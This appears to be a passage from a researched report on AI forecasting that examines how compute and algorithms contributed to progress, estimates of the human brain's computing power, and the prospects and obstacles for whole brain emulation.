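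They then trained networks at a range of sizes, and most of the missing gain seemed to come from the Transformer itself. Before 2017, the leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read a text one piece at a time while keeping a running memory. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.067, compared with 0.093 for the modern Transformer. An early-style Transformer without the later refinements had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The refinements therefore saved roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

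The fitted formulas show how much this matters. The figures for 10^19 and 10^22 FLOP are extrapolations from much smaller experiments.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Transformer's saving in compute to match the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | About 7-fold |
| 10^19 | 4.02 | 3.37 | About 49-fold |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | About 340-fold |

A smaller gain that also depended on scale came from changing how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with 1,000 times more compute would train a model about 155 times bigger on only 6.5 times more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found it was better to increase both equally, by about 32 times each. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of 2023 models, this change reduced the compute needed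 by a factor of 3.7.

The reconstructed total gain from algorithms for 2023 is 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new rule for dividing compute for a factor of 3.7, and everything else for a factor of about 2.6. The first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. For someone training with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would bring over ten years.

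The measured annual rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison. If developers invented nothing new and just trained the same kind of modern Transformer with more compute each year, their algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but not at all compared with a slightly older Transformer. Some of the reported "threefold a year" may therefore result from growing compute budgets, and forecasters who treat it as a separate source of growth would be counting some of the effect of compute twice.

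The exact numbers are uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained networks with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, on eight processors over three days, and extended the results to runs roughly 100,000 times larger. If the gap between the two exponents is wrong by 25% in either direction, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold, a range that includes the original estimate of 22,000. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes in training data or anything developed after 2023, including systems that reason in steps.

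Some evidence goes against a very strong version of their conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2's performance is now a modest target, but the model was much larger than the networks in the experiments, so both findings can be right. Still, algorithms have evidently helped people who weren't training at the largest scale.

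The result also suggests that progress was much less gradual than a steady threefold gain each year, because a single invention, the Transformer, accounts for 72% of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. When it arrived in 2017, the Transformer provided a gain of about 77-fold at the compute levels of the time, equal to about four years of progress at that average rate. But much of its value came later, as developers built larger systems, so a sudden discovery can still have a gradual effect if its benefits depend on compute that takes years to build.

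### How much compute it takes to find an algorithm

An innovation that helps at large scale can take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for experiments in the papers that introduced them. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. A typical notable model of 2023 used around 300 times as much. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute to test, because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and couldn't change the result.

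Barnett studied whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute. He found that about half of the innovations would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2. This seems to support McCarthy, since a good idea apparently doesn't need an enormous computer. But among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. Researchers were therefore spending more on their experiments as well as getting better chips.

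Barnett's figures, which come from published experiments, also leave out failed attempts and often the later work that showed an idea still helped in larger models. The omitted compute may be very large. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of models and 90% went into experiments. A successful idea can take little compute to test even if the search that produced it took a lot.

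More computing power can also help people recognise good ideas, as well as use them, because small experiments may mislead. The LSTM and Transformer curves from Gundlach and colleagues, if extended downwards, cross at around 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM does better. On a computer doing 500 million operations a second, about the speed Moravec reported for 1998, a run of that size would take between five and six hours. This is a very rough extrapolation, but someone who tried a Transformer on such a machine might reasonably have given up on it.

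### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of how algorithms and compute combine. In the usual model, C = A × T, where C is now the capability of the AI system, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is its training compute. Doubling either A or T doubles capability. Their alternative is an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms help only until A equals T.

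| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The two models give the same answers in every row except the second, where algorithms have improved a hundredfold and compute has stayed the same. The usual model predicts a hundredfold rise in capability, while the alternative predicts no rise until compute grows too. A forecaster who had only seen algorithms and compute grow together couldn't tell which model was right, but the two make very different predictions for a world in which compute stops growing. The difference also matters for whether AI systems that do research could improve themselves on a fixed supply of chips.

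Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach and colleagues have shown conclusively that the usual model is wrong. That is a strong claim to rest on such a long extrapolation, but the evidence points towards some dependence on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because they were building large systems. This would leave more hope for progress without more hardware, because if compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Nobody knows how much they would find, because the leading laboratories have never had to try for long.

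### Easier, or only possible?

Overall, the record favours the view that more compute makes AI easier to build. Chess, Go, weather forecasting and language modelling all improved by fairly regular amounts as compute multiplied. If compute only had to pass some minimum, extra compute beyond that point would have done little.

Compute can even replace an important idea, though this takes proportionally more compute at larger scales. The fitted formulas imply that an LSTM would need about 15 times more compute to match a Transformer that used 10^16 FLOP, and about 3,600 times more to match one at the typical scale of 2023. This resembles the invented smooth world described earlier, where a thousand times more hardware replaced one discovery. McCarthy was right that ideas were missing, since the Transformer was one of them, but much of its value would have been unattainable on the computers he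 thought were fast enough.

It is much harder to say how progress would have gone with only more compute or only better algorithms. The compute used for notable models has grown about fourfold a year and the leading companies' staff two- to threefold a year, while spending and data have also grown. More money buys more chips, but it also pays for the researchers who find better algorithms, and more chips let those researchers run more experiments. Studies that assign 60% or 88% of progress to compute are dividing up a process in which each part helped produce the others.

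Past records also can't rule out that human-level AI requires an idea no one has had yet. They cover tasks on which machines were already improving, so an ability that no amount of compute had yet begun to produce would hardly appear in them. A language model's loss could keep falling along the same smooth curve even if human-level AI needed another discovery as important as the Transformer.

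## How much computing power does a human brain have?

Scaling laws show how machines improve with more compute, but not how much compute human-level AI would take. The human brain provides a different kind of evidence, because it does human-level work on about 20 watts. If researchers could work out how much calculation a computer would need to do the same work, they would know how much compute ought to be enough for human-level AI, given the right program.

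AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP per second. They vary this much partly because they are estimates of different things. Some are for the compute a machine needs to do the tasks a brain does, by any method. Others are for the compute needed to copy the brain's mechanism, which can be vastly more if the copy includes a lot of biological detail. Most people define human-level AI by the tasks it can do, so the first kind of estimate is the relevant one.

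Studying the brain can only show that some amount of computing power is enough for the tasks the brain performs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when only one bridge exists. If the existing bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks and be confident that the same number will be enough. If it is steel, the builder has to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, the builder doesn't learn whether a better design would need far fewer.

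### Scaling up from part of the brain

Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million nerve fibres connect it to the brain, and each signals edges or movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. According to Moravec, a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

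The multiplier is open to dispute. Moravec had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10^13. He came to prefer size because neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ. Moravec used 0.02 grams, but Carlsmith cites another estimate, 0.4 grams, which would make the answer about twenty times smaller.

It is also unclear how much processing the retina does. Besides detecting edges and movement, it anticipates where moving objects will be, adjusts to changes in light and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the signals the retina's output cells send in response to natural images. Carlsmith made rough estimates for the whole brain by scaling up the computation in two of these networks, using several multipliers.

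| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second for each output cell | Whole retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and movement detection | 10^3 | 10^9 | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Network trained on salamander retinas | 10^7 | 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^19 |
| Network trained on primate retinas | 10^8 | 10^14 | 10^17 to 10^20 |

Unlike Moravec's programs, which find edges and movement, these networks are meant to predict the cells' exact signals. The computation they need per cell also depends heavily on how many cells share a network. The salamander network would need about 200 times as much per cell if it served around ten cells instead of 2,500. Carlsmith treats both results as weak evidence.

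Other estimates scale up from different tasks. The researcher K. Eric Drexler compared the brain with AI systems that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate text, and concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used a simulation of 10,000 neurons from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron, so a whole brain of 10^11 neurons would need about 10^15.

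### Counting connections

In 1999, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is twenty times his estimate based on the cerebellum, mostly because he assumed that every connection is always active.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* also uses connections, but measures how much communication they carry, in traversed edges per second (TEPS). On a computer, TEPS is the number of links a program can follow each second while searching a large network. In a brain, it is the number of times per second that a signal crosses from one neuron to another, which AI Impacts estimates at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14.

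To convert this into FLOP, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers, which typically followed about 1.9 billion links for every trillion FLOP they could perform. If brains had the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, they would perform between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP per second. AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether brains have this ratio. According to its summary page, it hasn't substantially reviewed the research since 2015.

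### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. One, which he calls the functional method, is to scale up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did. AI Impacts' estimate uses the communication method, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly.

The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets a minimum energy for any operation that erases information. This limits how many such operations a 20-watt brain can perform. The researcher Anders Sandberg calculated a maximum of about 2 × 10^22 per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, partly because experts disagree about the arguments, but he thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing power than these limits suggest.

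He relies most on the mechanistic method, which adds up the compute needed to model the signals between brain cells. The model only has to be detailed enough to perform the brain's tasks, so it can leave out any chemistry inside a cell that doesn't affect the signals it sends.

Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are his own degrees of confidence, and neuroscientists have no consensus. He also warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people who expected low figures.

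### The synapse calculation

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it can make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes reaching each one per second, and by the FLOP needed to model the effect of one spike.

| Input | Low | High | High ÷ low |
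|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 | 10 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10^13 | 10^17 | 10,000 |

Uncertainty about the FLOP per spike accounts for half the width of the range on a log scale. Middle values for all three inputs (about 3 × 10^14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike) give roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, the same as Carlsmith's best guess.

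The brain has nearly 100 billion neurons, with about 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. The average firing rate is harder to measure, because recordings tend to pick up the most active cells. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used about that rate as the average. But spikes take energy, and in a 2003 study Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. He estimated the actual average in the cortex at 0.16. If Kurzweil had allowed one calculation per second at each connection instead of 200, his figure would have been 10^14 calculations per second.

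The low value of 1 FLOP per spike comes from a very simple model, in which each spike requires a single addition: the synapse's strength is added to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. A spike's effect actually rises and fades over several milliseconds, which by one estimate takes 40 FLOP to model. The high value of 100 covers this and leaves room for other complications. Carlsmith thinks that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, would probably also take no more than 100 FLOP per spike.

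A model must also compute when each neuron fires. A simple rule from artificial neural networks, applied to every neuron 100 times a second, would take 10^13 FLOP per second for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron, would take about 10^17. These estimates span much the same range as those for synapses, and Carlsmith suspects that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary.

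Carlsmith's calculation counts no computation for the time between spikes, which is nearly all the time for a synapse that receives one spike per second. This is the biggest assumption in the estimate, and it isn't in the table. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, even when no spike has arrived. At 1 FLOP per update, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as counting 1 FLOP per spike. This choice alone can change the estimate as much as all the uncertainty in the table.

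AI Impacts' higher estimate is not independent evidence, because AI Impacts also multiplied the number of synapses by a firing rate. Its conversion then in effect counted about 530 FLOP per spike (a trillion divided by 1.9 billion), because supercomputers can do that much arithmetic for each link they follow. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in the number of FLOP per spike, the input researchers know least about.

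### Why the brain might need more

The strongest evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 paper by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex and found that they needed seven layers. Carlsmith estimates that the network performs about ten million multiplications, each followed by an addition, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second for one neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for 10^11 neurons, which is 20,000 times the top of the synapse range.

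Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, which makes the effect of an incoming signal depend on the neuron's voltage. When the researchers removed this effect, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. They also expected that a smaller network could imitate the full neuron.

A more basic problem is that predicting something can take more computation than the thing itself could usefully do. For example, a hurricane may be hard for a supercomputer to predict, even though nobody could use the hurricane to do the supercomputer's other work. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested testing this directly by teaching a real neuron to do something their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher figures, but Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the report, was very sceptical that a single neuron could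 do it.

Carlsmith also presents an argument from the shape of neurons, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy. A neuron receives most of its signals on branching fibres called dendrites. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and turning a total into an output takes 10. A neuron that adds up all its inputs together uses 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each process 100 inputs first and the cell body combines their results, the total is only 1,120 FLOP. Because the branches can't outnumber the inputs, processing in the dendrites can raise the total about elevenfold at most.

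That limit holds only if the model already processes every input at every time step. If it processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to update the branches every millisecond, including the branches could multiply the computation it needs by 100 or even 1,000. Carlsmith thinks processing in the dendrites is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when neurons fire.

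A small input can require a lot of computation, which weakens some experts' argument that a neuron's work must be simple because it receives and sends so little information. For example, finding the two prime factors of one number about 800 bits long took the equivalent of around 900 years on a single processor core. Neurons probably don't do anything like this, but we can't rule it out from the amount of information they exchange.

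Brain cells also send signals that the synapse calculation leaves out. Neurons release slow-acting chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, and glia, the brain's other main type of cell, can respond to activity at individual synapses. Carlsmith doubts that either adds much to the estimate. A neuron may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of some of these chemicals. There are about as many glia as neurons, but each glial cell seems to use far less energy than a neuron.

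He is less certain about gap junctions, which let electrical signals pass directly between cells. They are rarer than ordinary synapses but pass signals continuously. If a model has to update them every millisecond, they could require as much computing power as the synapses, even if there were only one gap junction for every thousand synapses.

### Why the brain might need less

Estimating a machine's computing power by counting its parts can give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith imagines applying the synapse method to Nvidia's V100, an AI chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock rate of 10^9 cycles per second. Counting 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The chip performs about 10^14, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. The synapse calculation could also be too high if each useful step in the brain involves many neurons.

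There is some evidence that the brain uses more computation than its tasks require. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that about ten variables can describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. One possible reason is that individual neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent a value that a digital computer could reliably store once. The brain also evolved under tight limits. Its cells are slow, it has to fit inside a skull and run on very little energy, and evolution couldn't start again with a better design. Engineers can avoid some of the computation that these limits make necessary.

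People can also do many things without their whole brain. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, yet some people who lack one reportedly have only mild intellectual difficulties. Carlsmith doesn't reduce his estimate by 80%, because the cerebellum uses less than 10% of the brain's energy and some skills, perhaps including surgery, may depend on it.

Overall, he finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing than those for a higher one, which fits the limited aim of his estimate. A simple model that performed the brain's tasks would make a lower figure credible, but showing that a high figure is necessary would mean ruling out every method that uses less computing power.

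### Comparison with current computers

When Carlsmith wrote his report in 2020, a V100 cost about $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performed around 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second, more than the top of his synapse range. Leading AI chips now perform at least 10^15 FLOP per second at the low precision that neural networks use. The table shows how many chips of that speed would match each estimate.

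| Estimate | FLOP per second | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the synapse range | 10^13 | One-hundredth of a chip |
| Moravec's figure, counting each instruction as one FLOP | 10^14 | One-tenth of a chip |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | 1 |
| Top of the synapse range | 10^17 | 100 |
| Top of AI Impacts' range | 3.4 × 10^17 | 340 |
| Beniaguev network for every neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 2 million |

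A cluster of 100,000 chips at this speed would perform 10^20 FLOP per second, which is 1,000 times the top of the synapse range. Developers already train leading models on clusters of this size. The brain would have more computing power than the largest machines only if an estimate like the one based on Beniaguev's network were correct.

These comparisons assume that memory and communication never slow down the arithmetic. At one byte per synapse, the strengths of all the brain's synapses would fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes. A leading AI chip has a few hundred gigabytes of fast memory, so storing the strengths would take hundreds or thousands of chips, even if one chip could do all the calculations. Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses, which was more memory than he had, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every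 time step. A machine that did the brain's tasks differently might need to store much less.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a machine can move data, is a separate limit. For each spike in the synapse calculation, the computer has to move the right synapse's strength from memory to the part of the chip that does the arithmetic. If the data arrive too slowly, much of the chip sits idle. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* suggests that communication may be a bottleneck for brains as well as for large computers. If so, a comparison based only on FLOP would make the brain look easier to match than it is.

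The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to develop the software. Evolution and years of learning have already shaped an adult brain, but a new chip has no program. Developing a program can take far more compute than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much.

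## Must a brain be simulated before a machine can match it?

Some people conclude that engineers must simulate a brain to reach human-level AI, because an adult brain already contains a working program they could copy. If these people are right, faster chips alone won't bring human-level AI much closer, because it also depends on progress in microscopes and neuroscience.

### The argument for copying the brain

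The argument has four premises:

1. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence.
2. Nobody has a theory of how the brain produces intelligence.
3. Without such a theory, the only way to build an equally capable machine is to copy the brain.
4. Copying the brain means simulating all of it, at least neuron by neuron.

Some researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI already exists, so they must reject the claim that the brain is the only example of general intelligence. Most critics accept that claim, and few dispute that we lack a theory of the brain, but they object to the conclusion drawn from these premises.

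Turing, Legg and Sutton thought search or learning could produce a capable program without copying the brain. McCarthy thought people would write the program themselves once they had the right ideas about intelligence. Moravec accepted the brain as a guide, but his retina estimate shows that he didn't think a machine had to reproduce the brain's cells.

Evolution is a counterexample to the claim that building intelligence requires either a theory of how it works or a brain to copy, because it produced the brain with neither. Defending the claim requires showing that engineers can't repeat evolution's search or find a shorter one, which is much harder than showing that neuroscience is incomplete.

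A weaker claim is that simulating a brain is a fallback. If every other approach fails, copying the brain should still work, so human-level AI can't be harder to build than a working copy of a brain, and it may be easier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats brain emulation in this weaker way, as an alternative route to AGI with its own bottlenecks, so a slowdown in machine learning wouldn't necessarily delay emulation.

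### How whole brain emulation would work

The best-known plan for simulating a brain came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the task into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer.

Scanning would probably destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve it chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop's participants agreed that each point in the image should measure about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Magnetic resonance imaging can scan a living brain, but it can't show anything smaller than about 7,700 nanometres because water moves within the tissue.

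Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses, identify the cell types and estimate the strength of each synapse, producing a database of the brain's parts. To run the model, a computer would repeatedly update the state of each part according to the signals that part receives from its neighbours. The model would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but these would take a tiny fraction of the computing power.

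Simulating a brain appeals to people who think we are far from a theory of intelligence, because the builders would need to know how each part responds to its neighbours but not why the parts together produce thought. The builders would still have to know which details to record and how to test the result, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim otherwise.

Suppose a system with input I has a state x that changes according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its states also change by the same rule f, apart from how the states are labelled.

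*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on someone's diary to show how imitating a person differs from emulating their brain. The model might copy the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none.

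Human-level AI doesn't need any particular person's memories, so a brain emulation meets a stricter standard than most definitions require. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that reproduces a particular person from one that has the full range of human behaviour and learning, which would be enough for human-level AI.

### The compute needed at each level of detail

Whole brain emulation works only if the model can leave out most of what happens inside a brain. For instance, an emulator for an old games console reproduces how the console processes bits but ignores the electric currents in its chips. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. They contrast it with turbulence, where small swirls affect large ones and a model has to include them all. If brains were like that, emulating them would be infeasible.

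Nobody knows which details a model can leave out, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements for several levels of detail. The table shows the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier year is based on trends in supercomputers and the later one on trends in ordinary computers. The last column is based on chips that perform 10^15 FLOP per second, like those in the previous section.

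| What the model tracks | FLOP per second | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable for $1 million | Current chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 | 1 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 | 1,000 |
| Electrical state of each small part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 | 10 million |
| The above, plus small molecules | 10^25 | 1 million | 2044–2087 | 10 billion |
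| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10 million | 2048–2093 | 100 billion |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 | 10^28 |

The processing figure for spiking neurons looks ten times too low. It is based on 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates per second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second.

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought an emulation would have to track something between individual spikes and small molecules. That would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP per second, a range spanning a factor of ten million. Two participants hoped a simpler model would be enough, and two others thought the first emulations might have to track the states or locations of protein complexes, which would take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP per second.

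A cluster of 100,000 current chips has enough raw speed for the spiking model, but it is 100 times too slow for the electrical one and 100,000 times too slow for the one that includes small molecules. The workshop's estimates are a thousand to ten billion times higher than Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s for doing the brain's tasks. So emulation gives only a very loose upper limit on the compute human-level AI would need.

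More recent estimates for simplified neurons are lower. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 10^14 FLOP per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One leading chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model would have to be spread over about four to seven chips.

### Simulations as large as a brain

In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich used only 27 processors to simulate a network with 100 billion neurons and 10^15 synapses, about as many as a human brain has. According to Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of large simulations, the model ran 4.2 million times slower than real time, so one second of activity took about 50 days. It produced no intelligent behaviour, and there was no reason to expect any, because the neurons were connected at random and the simulation covered only one second.

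Each of Izhikevich's processors could probably perform a few billion FLOP per second. Running his model in real time would therefore have taken around 5 × 10^17 FLOP per second, and a cluster of 100,000 current chips performs about 200 times that. Such a cluster might still move data too slowly to run the model in real time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the connections between chips now limit large simulations more than arithmetic does.

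Other teams ran smaller networks, usually at much higher speeds.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | About 50 days |
| Djurfeldt and colleagues, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | About 100 minutes |
| IBM, 2007 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 seconds |
| K computer, Japan, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 40 minutes |

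These runs tested how large a network the computers could handle. None could have been a copy of a human or mouse brain, because nobody has ever had a complete wiring map of any mammal's brain.

The Blue Brain Project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, aimed for more realism. Its researchers built a detailed model of a column of rat cortex with about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. In 2009 the project's director, Henry Markram, said that his team could build a human brain in ten years, but by 2019 there was still no simulated human brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took on related goals and received roughly €1 billion over a decade. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected".

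Researchers have since used large clusters of graphics chips to run simulations that approach the size of a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe these as feasibility studies with simplified neurons. The simulations show that the hardware can nearly run a network of that size, but they are far from showing that the network can do anything a person can.

### Worms, flies and mice

The worm *C. elegans* suggests that computing power is not the main obstacle to copying a brain. It is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons, which a home computer has more than enough power to simulate. Researchers published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work. Yet sceptics still complain, in the words of the essay on the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 website, that there is "no convincing digital worm".

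OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons send signals to the body, but the body sends none back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm added this feedback. It has 136 detailed neurons, a body with 96 muscles and simulated surroundings, and it zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real worm does. That is only one of a real worm's behaviours, which also include sleeping, searching for food and learning to avoid smells that it associates with harm.

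The wiring map of the worm C. elegans isn't enough to reproduce the worm's neural activity, because it shows which neurons connect but not everything about what each connection does. BAAIWorm's designers had to adjust the strengths of its synapses until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the map, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm simulation yet includes neuropeptides, one of the main kinds of signalling chemical.

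Researchers have mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, and a single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system of that size. Models based on this map have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. But these models mainly simulate responses to particular inputs. As of late 2025, nobody had simulated a fly brain with all its neurons active at their normal resting levels.

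Models of the mouse brain involve much more guesswork. The largest piece mapped in full detail is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. To model larger areas, researchers use algorithms to infer the missing connections. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, which is less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers fully checked only 104 of its 16,000 or so neurons.

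The cost of mapping a brain has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that a map of the mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's mistakes. AI tools have since improved enough to reduce the cost of correction considerably.

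Recording the activity of a living brain may be an even bigger obstacle. Nobody has yet recorded individual spikes from at least 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep this out of reach for mammals for the foreseeable future, so researchers will have to learn to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure, which they hope to do in small animals first. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the same project, suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that simulating a human brain is likely a few decades away.

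These results weaken the argument for copying the brain. People propose copying because we have no theory of the brain, but the work on the worm shows that copying also requires a good deal of theory. Modelers have to know whether to include neuropeptides, gap junctions or the brain's other cells, and neuroscientists can't yet answer that for an animal with 300 neurons. The results also undercut the weaker claim, because engineers can't fall back on copying a brain that nobody can emulate, although the brain still proves that a physical system can be intelligent.

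### Aircraft and Turing's Wager

A familiar objection is that aircraft don't copy birds. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but engineers succeeded with fixed wings and propellers, without first simulating feathers or flapping. A working example from nature can show that a goal is possible without showing the easiest way to reach it.

The analogy between aircraft and birds refutes the idea that people must always copy nature, but it is less useful as evidence about intelligence. Engineers could measure a wing's lift in a wind tunnel, work on one part of the problem at a time, and know they had succeeded when the machine flew. General intelligence covers many abilities, and people don't agree on how to measure it. Aircraft also lack many of a bird's abilities, such as building nests and raising young, and someone who wanted a machine with all of those abilities might learn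 more from studying birds.

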